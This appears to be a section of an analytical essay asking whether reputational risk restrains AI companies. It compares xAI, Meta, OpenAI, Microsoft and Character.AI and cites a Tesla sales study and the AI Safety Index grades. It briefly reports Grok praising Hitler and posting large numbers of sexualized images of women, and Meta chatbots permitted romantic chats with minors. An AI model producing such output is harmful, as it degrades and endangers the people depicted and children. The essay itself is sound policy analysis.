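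## Do these two cases refute the reputational argument?

There is a strong case that they do. The owners of xAI and Meta had valuable businesses besides the chatbots. Both firms had warnings of what might happen and went ahead anyway. When the harm became public, most users stayed and investors kept funding them, so the firms' leaders had little reason to regret their decisions. If reputation didn't restrain firms with this much to lose, it seems naive to expect it to restrain anyone else.

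The two cases refute the claim that every integrated firm will be careful, because a single counterexample is enough. They are compatible with the more modest claim that owning other businesses makes firms more careful on average. Defenders of the modest claim can also explain the two cases in several ways.

### Was the brake only slow?

Meta fits this explanation fairly well. It deleted the passages about romance with children just before Reuters exposed them, then tightened its chatbots' limits for teenagers three more times in under six months. The last and strictest change suspended AI characters for teenagers.

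xAI fits it badly. If the company had been learning from its scandals, each should have made its next release safer. In May 2025 it promised to control changes to Grok's instructions, and two months later Grok was praising Hitler. Five months after that, xAI gave everyone on X an image-editing tool with few limits. When it did restrict the tool, governments had probably done more to bring that about than anyone who could take their business elsewhere, with the possible exception of Apple.

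Reputational pressure that acts slowly is also of little use when a product works this fast. The New York Times estimated that Grok posted an average of 200,000 sexualized images of women a day at the height of the scandal. At that rate, a company that responded within a week, which is quick by most standards, would do so after more than a million such images had been posted.

### Did the firms misjudge the damage?

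Even if the leaders cared about their firms' reputations, a failure to foresee the scandals can't explain all of their choices. It may explain the first days of the image scandal, when Musk was posting a picture of himself in a bikini. But xAI kept spicy mode after the scandal, and SpaceX described the risk to investors and still offered the feature. At Meta, Clegg had predicted the backlash in writing.

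The commercial damage was also small, so an executive who expected little of it was right. The legal damage is harder to judge because most of the cases against xAI are still open. If courts impose very large penalties, Musk will have misjudged the risk.

Even then, the explanation would save little of the argument, because fear of scandal restrains only people who expect one. Executives who are excited about a product are likely to be too optimistic about it.

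### Did Tesla pay for Musk's conduct?

A scandal can also cost the owner's other businesses money, which someone looking only at the chatbot would miss. No one has measured what Grok cost Tesla, but in *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales*, Yale economists Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues (2025) estimated what Musk's politics cost the company. They used monthly registrations of new electric and hybrid cars in each American county from March 2020 to April 2025. They compared counties with different shares of Democratic voters before and after October 2022, when Musk completed his purchase of Twitter.

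Democrats had always been more likely than Republicans to buy Teslas, and the gap was widening until October 2022. Between an entirely Democratic county and an entirely Republican one, the gap in monthly Tesla sales per 10,000 registered vehicles would have grown by about 0.15 cars each month before then and shrunk by about 0.05 each month afterwards. With that change of about 0.2 cars a month, the Democratic county would after 30 months have been buying roughly six fewer Teslas a month per 10,000 vehicles than the old trend implied. Sales of other electric and hybrid cars rose by almost exactly as much as Tesla's fell.

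The first method assumes that the old trend would have continued. The second avoids that assumption by comparing Teslas with other electric and hybrid cars in the same counties, so a general shift of Democrats towards such cars cancels out.

| Method | Lost Tesla sales, October 2022 to April 2025 | As a share of actual Tesla sales |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the earlier trend | 1.02 million | 67% |
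| Compare with other electric and hybrid cars | 1.26 million | 83% |

The loss grew over time. In the first quarter of 2025, when Musk was leading the Trump administration's cost-cutting drive, Tesla would have sold about two and a half times as many cars without the effect.

Industry analysts doubted these numbers, according to Axios' *Musk's political foray cost Tesla huge sales, Yale study finds* (2025). Adding the estimated losses to Tesla's actual sales gives about a million cars a year, compared with about 671,000 in 2023, its best year in the United States. Gillingham replied that Tesla could have managed the higher output.

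A more serious problem is that both methods attribute to Musk any other change after October 2022 that turned Democrats away from Tesla more than Republicans. Tesla's models were ageing, and rivals were bringing out new electric cars. If Democrats were quicker to try those cars, the study would count some ordinary competition as a reaction to politics. Gillingham and colleagues also assumed that Musk's politics had no effect on Republican buyers, but a check against survey answers changed the total by less than a tenth. The true loss may well be smaller than a million cars, though only a very large error would make it unimportant.

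The study measures the effect of Musk's politics, not of Grok, and its data end more than two months before the Hitler posts. But it shows that spillover can be large between businesses that share neither a name nor a type of product. Tesla and Twitter had Musk in common, and he was offending the people most likely to buy his cars. Studies of toys and cars, which measure spillover between similar products, would miss a loss of this kind.

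The loss does not seem to have made Musk more cautious. Fortune (2025) reports that Tesla investors pleaded with him at the start of 2025 to step back from his government role. He left in May, perhaps partly in response. But in June he asked X users for politically incorrect statements to train Grok on.

Musk may not have believed that he was responsible for Tesla's troubles, since he could blame its ageing car models and the study did not appear until October. A company can lose many sales because of its owner's reputation even while reporting a record year, as Tesla did in 2023. So a large spillover restrains an owner only if he can see it, accepts that he caused it and cares enough to change.

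### Firms that held back

xAI and Meta are well known in this debate because they had scandals. Suppose ten firms consider releasing a romantic chatbot, and eight drop the idea because they fear for their reputation. The other two go ahead and cause an uproar. Anyone who counts scandals will find two failures of the reputational brake and no successes, although it worked four times out of five. Google's early caution with LaMDA would be just as obscure if ChatGPT had not made people ask why Google was behind.

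Microsoft, for one, faced a similar choice in public and refused outright. Rogelberg's *After Microsoft invested $13 billion into OpenAI* (2025) reports that on 23 October 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said of simulated erotica, "that's just not a service we're going to provide". He called the move towards erotic chatbots very dangerous. Windows Central's *Microsoft's AI boss Mustafa Suleyman says "we will never build a sex robot"* quotes him as saying that such products were not Microsoft's mission and that moving more slowly than rivals was an advantage. Duffy's *Microsoft AI CEO* reports that he wanted to make an AI that parents could trust their children to use.

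None of these reasons is explicitly about reputation, though wanting an AI that parents trust comes close. Microsoft also gave up little by refusing, since it sells mainly to employers and schools, few of which want a flirtatious assistant.

OpenAI is a better test because it wanted to offer the product. In mid-October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would produce erotica for verified adults, citing its principle to "treat adult users like adults". When the investor Mark Cuban warned that parents would abandon ChatGPT, Altman answered that OpenAI was not the world's moral police. OpenAI later postponed the launch from December to early 2026.

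In late March 2026 OpenAI put the plan on hold indefinitely. It said it first wanted long-term research on the effects of explicit conversations and emotional attachment, according to the AFP report *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026). Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the feature still had no launch date in September.

The Financial Times, which broke the story, found other reasons. Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Staff doubted that the feature suited the company's mission. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that OpenAI's advisers on well-being had unanimously opposed the feature,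 and that the company's age check mistook about 12% of minors for adults. With 100 million users under 18 a week, that error rate could have let about 12 million through. Engineers also had trouble stopping the model from describing illegal acts after training it on sexual material.

The investors weighed a small gain against a threat to the rest of the business, which is almost exactly the inequality from the first section. But OpenAI had other reasons to hold back besides reputation. The product did not work well enough, the company was closing other side projects that week, and it already faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to deaths.

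On 29 October 2025, Character.AI, the companion service run by Character Technologies, announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. It cited news reports and questions from regulators about what teenagers might encounter in such chats and how the chats might affect them. Bereaved families had been suing the company for a year. The change was a major concession for a firm whose main product was open-ended chat, but it came only after the alleged harm. Meta suspended its own AI characters for teenagers less than three months later, so the two firms ended up with similar restrictions.

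### What best predicts who held back?

| Firm | Integrated? | Mainly business customers? | Already facing serious lawsuits over harm to users? | Chief executive controls the votes? | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No | No | Refused to build erotic chatbots |
| OpenAI | Less so | No, but courting them | Yes | No | Shelved erotica before launch |
| Character.AI | No | No | Yes | No | Ended open-ended chat for minors |
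| Meta | Yes | No | Yes, mostly over its social networks | Yes | Allowed romantic chats with minors, then retreated |
| xAI | Yes | No | Not before the image scandal | Yes | Released spicy mode and kept it |

Integration is the worst predictor of a firm's risk-taking. Microsoft, Meta and xAI's owner all have many businesses but made very different choices, while the two firms with less to lose in other businesses both eventually held back.

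Business customers help explain Microsoft's refusal and perhaps OpenAI's retreat, since OpenAI's investors preferred products for companies. They can't explain Character.AI's case, because it had hardly any. Legal exposure fits Character.AI best and probably contributed at OpenAI, although OpenAI had shelved erotica months before eight state attorneys general sued it over harm to minors in October 2026 (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). But Meta loosened its chatbots even though states had been suing it over children's safety since 2023. Lawsuits seem to explain when a firm retreats better than they explain which firm will be careful from the start.

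Ownership could explain what all five firms did. The two whose chief executives control the votes went ahead, and the other three held back or withdrew. People inside Meta and OpenAI raised similar objections. Nobody could overrule Zuckerberg, but Altman needed his investors' money and could not outvote them.

A pattern across five firms is weak evidence, though, because two of them are in the table because of their scandals. The firms' choices also differed, since erotica for adults is not the same as romance with children. Meta and Google were cautious earlier, which shows that a founder's control does not by itself make a firm reckless.

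### How do independent reviewers rate the firms?

AI companies can also be compared by their published safety practices, not just by their scandals. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using 37 indicators and evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. The table shows the American firms.

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
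|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |
| Overall | C+ | C | C | D+ | F |

"Current harms" covers safety benchmark results, privacy, military use and the firm's record of incidents. "Risk assessment" covers tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks. A safety framework is a firm's written plan for what it will do if a model becomes dangerous. "Existential safety" covers plans for keeping control of systems that match or exceed human abilities.

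The reviewers marked xAI down for Grok's sexual images, and Meta for its sexual companion chatbots and the New Mexico verdict. They also found "gaping holes" in xAI's tests for dangerous abilities. xAI has a safety framework, but it doesn't tie dangerous test results to release decisions. The reviewers credited Meta with a more detailed framework than before and with beginning to address the loss of control over AI, but criticized it for keeping its danger thresholds secret and giving its board no power over releases.

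The grades depend heavily on what companies publish, so a secretive firm may do worse than it deserves. xAI did not answer the survey this time. The Future of Life Institute also has its own views, and one indicator is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. But the gap between xAI and the leaders is too wide for these problems to explain fully. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a newer project that examines how models behave as autonomous agents and also found large differences.

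### Do content scandals predict carelessness about severe risks?

A chatbot that insults people and a model that helps someone make a biological weapon are very different dangers. Someone could reasonably think that adults should be free to read erotica and also want strict controls on weapons. Musk's dislike of restrictions on speech is likewise consistent with his warnings, for more than a decade, that AI could threaten humanity's survival.

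In the index, however, companies that do better on current harms also tend to do better on severe risks. Whenever one of the five American firms had a lower grade than another for current harms, its grades were no higher than the other's in risk assessment, safety frameworks or existential safety, the three areas closest to severe risks. OpenAI comes closest to an exception, since the index places it slightly ahead of Anthropic on risk assessment, although both have a C+. When the letter grades of all nine companies are converted to numbers, the correlation between the current harms grade and the average of those three areas is about 0.7, where 1 would be a perfect match.

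That figure probably overstates the link. Reviewers who have just read about Grok's images may mark xAI more harshly on everything else. The Chinese firms Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are also clear exceptions to the link, since each got a C- on current harms, better than Meta, but an F for risk assessment.

The way a scandal came about is better evidence of how a company would handle severe risks than how offensive it was. Spicy mode alone is weak evidence of how xAI would handle a model that could help with weapons. The release of an image editor despite repeated warnings, while senior safety staff were leaving, is stronger evidence because the same leaders would decide what to do about a dangerous test result. xAI also released Grok 4 without a safety report the day after the Hitler posts. The link between scandal and the handling of severe risks is weaker at Meta, since its work on those risks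 improved in the year after the chatbot scandal.

A clean record on offensive content is not much reassurance either. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, like Meta, had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to certain dangers. Some made a pause depend on what their competitors did.
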